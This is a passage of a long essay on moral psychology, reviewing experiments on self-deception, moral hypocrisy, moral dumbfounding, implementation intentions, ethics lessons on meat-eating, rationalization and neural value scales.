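These people wanted to look good, but it isn't obvious to whom. When the researchers said that the stranger would find out how the decision was made, 80 per cent tossed the coin instead of 50 per cent, but they kept the better task just as often. As the press-secretary view would predict, an audience made people try harder to look fair without making them fairer. But half had tossed the coin even when the stranger would never hear of it, and the only audience a mirror adds is oneself, so people may also have wanted to look good to themselves.

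It is also unclear whether people who make a show of fairness believe it themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes three studies in which 256 people divided money between themselves and someone else. They were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. The researchers took this as a sign that hypocrites aren't deceiving themselves. If so, hypocrites are knowingly pretending, unlike press secretaries in Kurzban's sense. But the result also fits von Hippel and Trivers's theory, in which people can act on information they sincerely deny. Researchers could test between these explanations by paying people to answer truthfully about whether they had obeyed the coin.

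Batson's group found much the same pattern several times, and the money-dividing studies found hypocrisy with a different task. The evidence is weaker for a related finding, that people judge a selfish act more leniently when they or members of their own group commit it. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Robertson and colleagues, following a plan they had registered in advance, failed to reproduce the original results in 2024.

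### When a flattering conclusion is reasonable

In *motivated reasoning*, wanting a conclusion to be true affects how someone looks for, remembers or weighs the evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda made the case for it in 1990, but argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it well enough, in their own eyes, to convince an impartial observer. Someone who wants the better task can start to build such a justification by tossing a coin.

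But a conclusion can look motivated when it isn't. Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent sure that she rarely eats cake. Her colleague Omar has never thought about it and considers it an even chance. Both then notice that she has had cake twice this week. Let's say that such a week has a 10 per cent chance of happening to someone who rarely eats cake and a 40 per cent chance of happening to someone who often does. Bayes' rule, which says how much evidence should change a belief, gives the probability that Ruth rarely eats cake as

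(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

for her, and

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20

for Omar. He may well think she is kidding herself, but both of them reasoned correctly from what they already believed. Ruth's earlier belief may have been wishful, but nobody can tell that from her conclusion.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by giving people feedback about their abilities and checking their new beliefs against Bayes' rule. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) reports that early studies of this kind found that people gave good news too much weight and bad news too little, but some later ones did not find this or found the opposite.

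A better method is to assign people goals at random. If half of them are told they will have to persuade somebody, the two halves should still have started with the same beliefs on average. Any large difference that then appears between them probably comes from the goal.

### Something to gain from confidence

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, used this method. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and compared each person's score with those of three others. Half then learned that they could win €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group of four. An honest estimate gave them the best chance of winning a further €3, so they had nothing to gain by boasting.

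People expecting an interview put their chance at 62.0 per cent on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8. The difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant. It would not have been significant without one person in the comparison group who estimated 5 per cent. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with another 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8 per cent against 54.4, or 0.32 standard deviations.

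Exactly half the people in each group must have been in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50 per cent. People with no interview ahead of them were already too confident, by 7.8 points in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second. Expecting an interview added another 4.2 and 6.4 points. Only these added points support the press-secretary view. A defender of that view could argue that the initial overconfidence also comes from persuasion, because people are so used to persuading others that they are always somewhat prepared to do it. That may be true, but the experiments don't show it.

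In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied debaters at international competitions who were randomly assigned a side to argue. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted in favor of their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side, and even when the researchers offered ten times as much money for accurate answers.

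Assigning sides at random rules out the possibility that debaters already agreed with the position they argued for, but not a simpler effect of preparation. Someone who has just spent time thinking of arguments for a sugar tax knows more arguments for it than against it, and could honestly conclude that it is a good idea without having set out to persuade herself.

The same problem affects an experiment in which Smith, Trivers and von Hippel paid people to write persuasively about a man called Mark (*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, 2017). Scientific American's *Living a Lie* gives the details. The 306 participants learned about Mark from short videos, which they could stop watching at any break. Some saw him return a lost wallet at first and later punch a friend, while others saw his behavior improve. People paid to make him sound likable stopped sooner if the pleasant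 videos came first, and they came away with a higher opinion of him.

Von Hippel thinks people intuitively understand that they will be more convincing if they convince themselves first. But a writer who needs to make Mark sound nice, and has watched him return a wallet and do the recycling, may stop watching because she has enough material. She will then think well of him because she has seen only his good side.

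Soldà and colleagues let people choose which facts to learn about themselves. Their 600 online participants took a general-knowledge test with 30 scored questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their own score for a reward. The others estimated their score first. Relative to their real scores, the essay writers' estimates were 0.82 of a question higher than the others'.

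Some participants could first check whether they had got ten questions of their choice right. People who were about to write the essay had been right on 80 per cent of the questions they checked, compared with 67 per cent for people who were about to estimate their score. The essay writers had also got about 80 per cent of the whole test right, so their ten questions were a fair sample and don't suggest cherry-picking. Most of the difference came from the people estimating their score, who checked questions they were likely to have got wrong, which is sensible if you want to know your score. In a laboratory version with 100 students, however, the essay writers did choose questions that flattered them. Soldà and colleagues also expected the essay to have a bigger effect on confidence when people could choose their own feedback, because that leaves more room for wishful thinking, but they found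 no clear evidence of this.

### Does believing it help?

To find out whether confidence makes people persuasive, researchers have to change people's confidence without changing their ability. Schwardmann and van der Weele did this by having a computer draw a coloured ball for each contestant before the interviews. For contestants in the top two of their group, 15 of the 20 balls were black and 5 were red. For the rest, the numbers were reversed. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but the colour was misleading a quarter of the time. As a result, luck made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well.

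Each contestant then told each interviewer, in one sentence, their own probability of having been in the top two. The interviewers could win money by judging accurately. Each extra percentage point of confidence that came from a lucky ball raised the interviewers' estimate of the contestant by 0.32 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.57.

We can use this to estimate what self-deception was worth. The prospect of an interview had raised people's confidence by 4.2 points, which should improve an interviewer's estimate by about

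4.2 × 0.32 ≈ 1.3 points

on a scale from 0 to 100. With the larger effect from the repeat experiment, the gain would be about 2 points. Natural selection could work with an advantage that small, given enough generations, but nobody would notice it in an interview.

The most useful result for von Hippel and Trivers's theory is that when two contestants both said "70 per cent", the one who was privately more confident still tended to get the better evaluation. Something besides the words, perhaps in the face or voice, seems to have shown what people believed. But a stated number one point higher was associated with about as much improvement in evaluation as a private belief one point higher, so a bold liar could do well too.

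In some sessions, the interviewers first read a three-minute lesson on spotting liars. The contestants' private confidence did not seem to influence these interviewers, which would fit the idea that listeners can adapt. But very few contestants in those sessions drew a misleading ball, so it is hard to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

Other evidence that self-deception makes people more persuasive is weaker. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people who had formed a more favourable opinion of Mark wrote more convincing essays in his favour, but good writers might also be better at persuading themselves. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people, but charm could produce both the overconfidence and the high ratings. Soldà and colleagues' reviewers estimated scores about half a question higher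 for people who wrote their essay before estimating their own score, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the writers' real scores. In a further analysis, the researchers attributed greater persuasiveness to the writers' extra confidence. However, they used the order of the tasks to isolate the effect of confidence, and that order could affect the essay in other ways.

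*The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that half-believing a claim hides the signs of deception. It measured changes in how well people's skin conducts electricity, which depends on sweating. When people claimed to have done well without being sure they had, their skin still responded somewhat as it does during a lie. The paper speculates that self-deception might be involved. But an interviewer can't measure a contestant's sweat, so the signs that remain may not matter in conversation.

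Hugo Mercier, who thinks reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments, told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. A one-sentence interview can't test this, since nobody has to work with the contestant afterwards. A two-year study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys comes closer to testing it. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular, but those who were overconfident about their intelligence did not. Classmates had often been able to watch the boys play, so the popularity wasn't just a first impression.

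### Flattery without an audience

People could have flattering false beliefs about themselves for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. They might be protecting their self-esteem or trying to keep their beliefs consistent with what they have already said or thought about themselves. Or, as Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests, they might fill gaps in their knowledge with the most plausible story.

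| Why people are wrong about themselves | Are the mistakes flattering? | Are they bigger before trying to persuade someone? |
|---|---|---|
| To persuade others | yes | yes |
| To protect their self-esteem | yes | no obvious reason |
| To stay consistent | if they already think well of themselves | no, though speaking may change beliefs afterwards |
| To fill a gap | only if the plausible story is flattering | no |

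Self-esteem is a good explanation of why people with no interview ahead were overconfident, and it fits Batson's mirror result. The schoolboy results are evidence against one version of it, since overconfidence didn't predict better mental health, though it could still have made the boys feel better briefly.

A newer experiment, *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025), involved no persuasion. People who had seen the answers to one test overestimated how well they would do on the next without that help, and their overconfidence faded after they got bad results. They may have enjoyed feeling clever. But it's also hard to know which answers you would have got right without looking, so they may have made an honest mistake that the bad results corrected.

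Consistency can explain Soldà and colleagues' main result, because their essay writers had told someone they did well before they estimated their scores. Participants who argued in the choice-blindness experiments also moved towards what they had said. Consistency can't easily explain Schwardmann and van der Weele's result, because their contestants had said nothing yet. The contestants had also received no new information about their performance, which rules out the accidental effects that may have influenced the debaters and Mark's biographers. In the repeat experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether people wanted to appear consistent to the experimenter, to feel less guilty about lying, or to enjoy looking forward to a win, and found no evidence for any of these.

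So the best evidence that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others is a difference of four to six points in how they rate their chances. The experiment concerned test scores, and nobody had to explain their actions, so it doesn't show that excuses like Ruth's work the same way.

### Confessions and the case of the free pizza

Some people don't flatter themselves. In Batson's first study, the 16 students who took the better task couldn't use a coin flip as an excuse, but they could have said that anyone would have done the same. Nearly all of them declined to call their choice moral.

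Sie thinks the students may have been too hard on themselves. She imagines someone who kneels to help pick up spilled groceries and finds an expensive bracelet. If another helper arrives a moment later, the finder doesn't owe him an equal chance of getting it. The students were similarly lucky to be the ones who got to choose. Sie suggests that when researchers raise the question of fairness, people accept a rule they don't follow in ordinary life and don't need to, and then condemn themselves for breaking it. If she is right, their mistake made them look worse than they were.

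A defender of the press-secretary view could reply that the people who confessed lost nothing by it, since they kept the raffle ticket, and that owning up makes a person seem honest. But the defender would also count the coin tossers' high ratings as an attempt to impress. If high and low ratings both show that people want to impress, the ratings can't be evidence for the view.

People also claim to be more selfish than they are. A man who spends his Saturday carrying a neighbour's sofa down four flights of stairs may say he only came for the pizza. Perhaps he thinks talking about kindness would sound pompous, and the joke makes him look better. If his reasons are shaped to impress others, we would expect him to mention the pizza to friends who tease do-gooders and his fondness for the neighbour to someone who admires kindness, and to mean it each time. If he gives everyone the same answer,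 including people who would think less of him for it, he probably isn't saying it to impress them.

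## Does conscious reasoning change what people do?

The man says he only came for the pizza after he has carried the sofa downstairs, so his reason can't affect whether he carries it. But if he comes to believe it, he may ask about food before he agrees to help the next neighbour. The strictest version of the press-secretary view rules this out. If reasoning only explains what people do, giving them different reasons should change what they say but not what they do.

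### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

The original study of moral dumbfounding, which Haidt cited as evidence that judgement comes before reasoning, was small and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 University of Virginia students for *Moral dumbfounding*. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the design, in which students judged three stories and responded to two odd requests, one of which was to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach. In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

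An interviewer then argued against whatever reason a student gave for condemning Julie and Mark. A student who mentioned inbreeding, for example, was reminded that they had used contraception. At the start, 20 per cent of students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end only 32 per cent did. Haidt told Sommers (2005) that some of the others were flustered, while some calmly said that it was just wrong and they couldn't explain why. If their verdict had depended on their reasons, they should have given it up when the reasons failed.

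But perhaps the reasons hadn't failed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The claim that the relationship would not suffer scored 25 on average, and the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences scored 20. The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. Nobody changed sides after hearing the counterargument, and 15 of the 21 said they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or thought they were supposed to assume that no harm occurred.

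In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to condemn the act. Only 14 students both believed the story was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Four of the 14 had condemned Julie and Mark. After an interview about the inconsistency, only one still condemned them and could not resolve it.

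McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply in *Reasons or rationalizations* that those interviews put pressure on people too, in this case to be consistent. They also argue that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it was your reason. Suppose Pat turns down a swim because getting changed is too much effort. His friend adds that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!", even though the crowd had nothing to do with his decision.

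McHugh and colleagues tested this online with 502 people. Of the 125 who said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 66 also endorsed one of the beliefs that were supposed to explain why other people condemned it. They therefore credited people with a reason only if they had also mentioned it without prompting. To count as condemning the act because of possible harm, people also had to object to other risky activities, such as boxing and rugby. By these rules, 345 people could count as having no reason, and 69 of them (20 per cent) chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." By the rules Royzman and colleagues used, the figure was 9 out of 84, or 11 per cent.

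The boxing test is too strict. Someone can reasonably worry about damage to a family while accepting that boxers get bruised. In an earlier study of 111 people, only one passed every part of the test. People can also have reasons they fail to put into words. Still, some people do seem dumbfounded, though far fewer than the original study suggested. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) also supports this, with rates of 20 and 16 per cent.

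For the press-secretary view, it matters more that few people changed their verdict. Of the 379 people in the online study who at first condemned Julie and Mark, 27 (7 per cent) stopped doing so after reading the counterarguments. That could mean that reasons have little influence on such verdicts, or that most readers found these counterarguments unconvincing.

One way to test this is to give people reasons instead of taking them away. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) compare Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home without harming anyone. We still condemn him for the risk. In their version of the story, Julie and Mark are first cousins. Some readers saw a list of three things that could have gone wrong, such as a pregnancy, and others saw three irrelevant changes, such as a holiday in Switzerland. On a scale from 1 to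 7, the first group rated the act 5.04 for wrongness and the second 4.57. A story about eating flesh from a corpse produced a similar gap, 6.46 against 6.11. These differences are small, at 0.23 and 0.29 standard deviations, but readers had only three sentences to think about.

Thinking about reasons can also affect judgements when people come up with the reasons themselves. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports three experiments in which some people were told to think about their reasons and others to rely on intuition. Those told to think about their reasons were more likely to oppose harmful actions and to support actions that prevented harm.

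Some moral judgments also change more easily than others. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, a story about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week. At first, 75 people called this wrong, but after the counterarguments only 47 did. For a story about a family who eat their dead dog, the number barely changed, from 162 to 158. The difference may be that most people had thought about when a promise is binding but had never discussed eating a pet. That seems more likely than their having better reasons for condemning the family.

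In McHugh and colleagues' explanation of dumbfounding, roughly, we learn to class acts as wrong by repeatedly treating them as wrong until the response becomes automatic. Often nobody discusses the reasons, especially for a taboo. But an automatic response can also begin with a rule that someone applied deliberately. Suppose a woman gave up pork at twenty because of an argument about pigs. At fifty, bacon disgusts her and she has forgotten the argument. An interviewer would find her dumbfounded, even though reasoning led to both her verdict and her thirty years without pork.

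### From intending to doing

Most people who give a verdict on Julie and Mark will never have to act on it. Intentions are a better test because people can go on to carry them out or not. People who intend to exercise do more of it than people who don't, but this is weak evidence that intentions affect behaviour, because people who already exercise will naturally intend to continue. Researchers need to change some people's intentions and then see whether their behaviour changes too.

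Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) collected 47 tests of this kind in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, including only interventions that had changed what people intended. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with a control group, and behaviour rose by 0.36. An increase of 0.36 means that the average person in the treated groups did better than about 64 per cent of the people in the control groups, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

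So changing what people say they will do tends to change what they do, but only by about half as much. Some of the change in behaviour may have had other causes, since a programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions mattered less when people had little control over the behaviour, and when it was something people do often in the same setting, so that habit could take over. Ruth's resolution to eat less cake should therefore work better at a wedding than in the office, where she has cake at the same table with the same people whenever a colleague leaves.

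Ruth might do better with a more specific plan. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal, such as "I'll eat less cake", from an *implementation intention*, which links a situation to a response, such as "If someone offers me cake at a farewell, I'll ask for tea." Making the plan takes conscious thought, but carrying it out should take little, because the plan makes the situation easier to notice and the response more automatic.

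Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found that making a plan improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests. This is striking because the comparison groups typically had the same goal and lacked only the plan. In *Do Implementation Intentions Help to Eat a Healthy Diet?*, Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues (2011) found an effect of 0.51 for plans to add healthy food, but only 0.29 for plans to cut down on unhealthy food, which is the kind Ruth needs.

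These averages are probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect, and averages can't include results that researchers never shared. Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague later gathered 642 tests, with average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 depending on the outcome, but collecting more published studies doesn't fully remove this bias. Large trials in ordinary settings are a useful check.

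In one such trial, Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied employees whose company offered free flu vaccinations. Of those sent a plain reminder, 33 per cent got vaccinated. The rate was 4 percentage points higher when the reminder also prompted employees to write down a date and time, but a prompt to write down only the date had no clear effect. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) had some of 877 gym members choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks. Those who planned went no more often than those who didn't, although most of the planners thought planning helped.

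A vaccination takes one visit, while going to the gym means carrying out the plan repeatedly. Even so, the 4-point difference in vaccination is hard to reconcile with the idea that conscious thought only explains conduct. People had no need to justify a vaccination they hadn't had yet, and few others would have seen what they wrote. Even if fear of illness drove the planning, as Nietzsche might have claimed, it led to vaccination more often in people who wrote down a time.

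### An argument about meat

Flu reminders help people do what they already want to do. In an ethics class, people can also hear that they shouldn't want a certain product, or at least that they should stop buying it.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 philosophy students to a lesson on eating meat or, for comparison, one on giving to charity. The first group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that causing pain is wrong without a good enough reason, that factory farming causes a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat isn't a good enough reason. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a video.

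Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. If the students had only been saying what their teachers wanted to hear, their food purchases should not have changed. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students and looked at purchases large enough to be a meal. The share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

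A drop from 52 to 45 means students gave up roughly one meat purchase in seven or eight. We can't tell from the study why they did. It might have been Rachels's argument, the video, an enthusiastic teaching assistant, or the thought of being seen with a burger by someone from their discussion group. Byrnes would expect even imagining a classmate seeing them to have some effect.

A second study by the same researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, narrows this down a little. All 730 students read Rachels and discussed him, but only half saw a film with footage of factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference. Among the far fewer students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent. Every student had a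 lesson on meat this time, so something else on campus could have caused the fall. But the fall was the same size as in the first study, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

The effect of a single lesson can also last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave American college students a 50-minute talk on meat, the climate and health. Those students then bought meat about 5.6 percentage points less often than students who had heard a different talk, and the difference persisted for three years. Because the talk appealed to their health as well as to the climate, the study can't isolate the effect of moral argument. But it does show that information people hear once, and have to understand to use, can affect what they eat long after anyone is likely to ask them about it.

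Conscious reasoning can change what people do even if an argument only redirects an existing passion, which is how Hume could explain both the students and the man who gave up pork. The slogan about the press secretary leaves out this kind of influence.

### People who think about ethics for a living

If one class can reduce meat-eating by an eighth, we might expect twenty years of teaching such classes to change behaviour much more. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American ethics professors, other philosophers, and professors in other subjects. They asked about things like voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against what the professors had done.

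Ethicists behaved about as well as everybody else. The gap between opinion and conduct was widest for meat. Sixty per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But in the same survey, 37 per cent of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy. The differences in reported meat-eating were small enough to be due to chance.

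The two groups were 41 points apart in how many said eating meat was bad, but only 8 points apart in how many had eaten it the night before. Stated values that vary so much more than conduct can't be a very good guide to it. This doesn't mean any particular ethicist was a hypocrite, since 40 per cent of the ethicists didn't think eating meat was bad, and all the meat-eaters could in principle have come from that group. One dinner is also a crude measure of anyone's diet.

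Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists generally behaved no better than their colleagues. Meat was an exception. The ethicists held stricter views on eating it and reported eating less. So studying ethics doesn't inevitably produce the gap found among American ethicists between their views on eating meat and their diets.

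It is harder to explain why an ethics class would affect students when a career in ethics has so little effect on their professors. Professors choose their subject, and perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics. Or perhaps an argument has most of its effect the first time someone encounters it. A student who has never thought about factory farming learns something from Rachels, while his professor has known the argument and several replies to it for decades. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. If so, an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong can keep eating it and still meet that aim, as long as her colleagues eat it too.

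### When the reason comes second

If an ethicist orders steak and only then thinks of a reply to Rachels's argument against eating meat, her reply can't have affected her order. On Cushman's theory, though, reasons invented after a choice can still guide later choices.

The argument starts from a difference between planning and other guides to behaviour. To plan, a person needs beliefs about what leads to what and desires for some of the results. Planning is slow but works in new situations. Instincts, habits and social norms are quick, and they often work because evolution, experience or other people have already eliminated worse responses. But a habit only prompts an action, without any record of why that action turned out well, so a person can't use the learning behind it to plan.

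Suppose Ruth phones her mother every Sunday evening. She never decided to. Over the years, Sunday calls went well and missed Sundays led to hurt silences, and the habit grew. Rationalization in Cushman's sense would then go like this:

1. Sunday evening comes and Ruth picks up the phone out of habit. No thought about her mother's feelings causes it.
2. She wonders why she always calls on Sundays, and treats the habit as if she had chosen it for a reason. This is how she would interpret a friend who did the same.
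3. She asks what she would have to believe and want for the call to make sense. She settles on the belief that her mother is lonely on Sundays and the desire that she shouldn't feel forgotten.
4. As an account of what made her pick up the phone, this is false. But it may be a good guess about why the calls had gone well, and so about why the habit formed.
5. In August, Ruth will be walking in the mountains without a signal. The habit is useless there. The belief and the desire suggest that she should call on Saturday and ask her brother to visit on Sunday.

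The new plan depends on the guess in step 3. If Sunday calls had gone well because her mother likes to talk after a favourite television programme, the Saturday call may be disappointing. Cushman's argument allows for some wrong guesses, as long as people do better overall by making such guesses than by leaving their habits unexplained.

The most damaging objection may be Jonathan Ellis and Schwitzgebel's, in their commentary *Rationalization in the Pejorative Sense*. They think Cushman has picked an atypical kind of rationalization. In the usual kind, something irrelevant to the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion, and they then look for arguments to support it. This can happen before an act as well as after, and it can concern a general belief rather than an act. It also has costs that Cushman's account obscures.

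Suppose a man notices that a cashier has given him £10 too much change, and keeps it. On the way home he decides that the shop overcharges everybody anyway. The same process gave Ruth a sensible plan for August, but it has made this man a slightly worse person. He kept the money only because he wanted it, so the belief didn't uncover any hidden wisdom in his choice. It may also make it easier for him to steal a bottle of wine from the shop next week.

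This is a strong objection to calling rationalization rational. Whether rationalization helps depends on whether there was anything to learn from the original behaviour, and on whether the person looks for the likeliest reason or the most convenient one. If the press-secretary view is right about how people choose their reasons, they will mostly choose convenient ones. Even so, invented reasons can change what happens next, as Ruth's and the shopper's both do.

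The direct evidence for such effects mostly concerns preferences and opinions, such as the holidays people came to favour and the political attitudes that shifted after choice blindness. Researchers have not yet shown how often an invented reason later changes something as substantial as a diet or a habit of stealing.

A reason that one person invents can also affect other people. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) explain how people and AI systems might learn what is appropriate in a given setting. They model a person's decisions as a kind of prediction, in which the brain uses memory and the present situation to fill in what would come next, much as a language model continues a text. In their theory, people follow *conventions* because of precedent, and a behaviour becomes a *norm* when there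 is a convention of approving or disapproving of it.

On this theory, a justification can shape what people in a community do once they have heard it often enough to remember it, even if it wasn't true of the first person who gave it. Jones's neurology teachers, for example, called valerian an "antispasmodic" only to have something to tell their students, but a student who believed them had a new reason to prescribe it. If that student then gave it to a patient with spasms who had never been called hysterical, the teachers' excuse would have been a cause of the prescription.

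The same could happen in Ruth's office. If enough people say "it's a special occasion", newcomers will learn that cake is for occasions. Some will turn it down on an ordinary Tuesday, and people may disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Doris described how Ruth's colleague could hold her to her own excuse, but here people who never made the excuse are held to it too. Leibo and colleagues present a theory, not an experiment on excuses. Researchers could test this part of it by giving several groups different justifications for the same custom and seeing whether the groups behave differently in a situation the custom doesn't cover.

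### How much changes, and when

In the studies that measured both, people's conduct changed less than what they said.

| Comparison | Gap in what people said | Gap in what people did |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions reviewed by Webb and Sheeran | 0.66 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Meat lesson against charity lesson | 14 points | 7 points |
| Before and after the second meat lesson | 17 points | 7 points |
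| Ethicists against professors outside philosophy | 41 points | 8 points, possibly due to chance |

The rows measure different things, so they can't meaningfully be averaged. In the first three, where researchers tried to change people's minds, behavior changed about half as much as opinion, or a little less. In the last row, where nobody's opinion was changed, most of the difference in opinion did not show up in what people ate at dinner. People's existing stated values may be a worse guide to their behavior than a recent change in those values.

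This effect is modest for any one decision. If Ruth reads a persuasive article about sugar, we shouldn't expect her to skip much more than one slice in eight. But the effect is still too large to fit the theory that reasoning only explains what people do, especially since most of these studies used a single lesson, message or plan.

Timing seems to matter a good deal. The planning prompts and the meat lessons reached people before they had to choose, when they had no cake or burger to defend. The dumbfounding interviews began after people had given a verdict, and hardly anyone changed it. It also helps if the argument tells people something new, if the behaviour isn't yet a habit, and if one action is enough to carry out the decision. Ruth has almost none of these advantages at the table on Thursday. She has heard about sugar before, she has eaten cake at every farewell for years, and she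 is already holding a fork. On Monday, before the cake is in front of her, she could tell the organiser not to cut her a slice.

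## Are values of one kind in the brain?

If Ruth says nothing on Monday and has to decide on Thursday whether to eat cake, her taste for cake and her concern for her health both affect her choice. On the one-kind view, a principle is the same type of thing as an appetite, so one process in her brain should weigh both on one scale. If reflective values are a different type of thing, a separate system might be able to overrule appetites without having to outweigh them.

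### One scale for unlike things

According to the *common-currency hypothesis*, the brain compares unlike options on a single scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that economists assume such a scale because consistent choice requires one. If someone prefers cake to fruit, fruit to crisps and crisps to cake, no single scale can represent their preferences. People's choices are at least partly consistent, so neuroscientists looked for such a scale in the brain.

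Most of them used functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) combined 13 such studies, whose rewards included money, food, reputation and looking at attractive faces. It marked the spot in each study where activity tracked value most strongly. The spots clustered in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. We can call this the value area.

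The same area could respond to cake and to money without putting them on one scale. Levy and Glimcher therefore proposed a stricter test: if Ruth would be equally happy with a slice of cake or £3, the area should be equally active for each. They knew of two studies whose results met this test. One, also reported in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, found that activity in part of the value area tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces. But all the studies they reviewed involved money, which people already use to compare unlike things. A common scale might be less apparent if people had to choose between a friend's company and a clean kitchen.

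Another problem is that good things attract attention. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that brain activity that rises with a reward may reflect how much the reward stands out rather than how good it is. Punishments help separate the two, because losing £50 is as striking as winning it but has the opposite value. Even activity that does track value may not encode all values in the same way. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, people chose for themselves and for others. Activity in the value area rose with value in both cases, but the researchers could detect a shared code only in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is higher up.

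None of these rewards is a principle, and some people say that no amount of money could compensate them for giving up certain values. A 2014 blog post about Levy and Glimcher's review suggests that such values should appear as a break in the scale, both in people's choices and in their brains. Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) looked for something like this by offering people real money to sign statements that contradicted their values. When people refused the money, brain areas linked to retrieving rules were more active, and Berns's team concluded that these people were following a rule instead of weighing costs and benefits. But the offers only went up to $100, so some of them might have accepted a larger offer. Remembering a rule could also be one step in weighing it against the money.

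### Impatience

Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) gave the best-known evidence for two systems. They scanned students choosing between a smaller gift voucher soon and a larger one later. Several areas linked to reward, including part of the value area, were more active when one of the vouchers was available that day. Other areas, used for planning and calculation, were active whatever the delay. McClure's team proposed that an impatient system values only immediate rewards, while a patient system values both immediate and delayed ones. Their proposal resembles the traditional picture of appetite against reason.

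But a single system would also be more active when a reward is immediate, because people discount delayed rewards. Suppose Ruth discounts according to Ainslie's hyperbolic formula, with k at 0.05 per day. If she can have £20 today or £25 in two weeks, the options are worth £20 and £14.70 to her now, or £34.70 in total. If we delay both by two weeks, they are worth £11.80 and £10.40, or £22.20 in total. An area that tracked the value of all rewards would therefore respond more to the first choice, and researchers could easily mistake it for one that tracked only immediate rewards.

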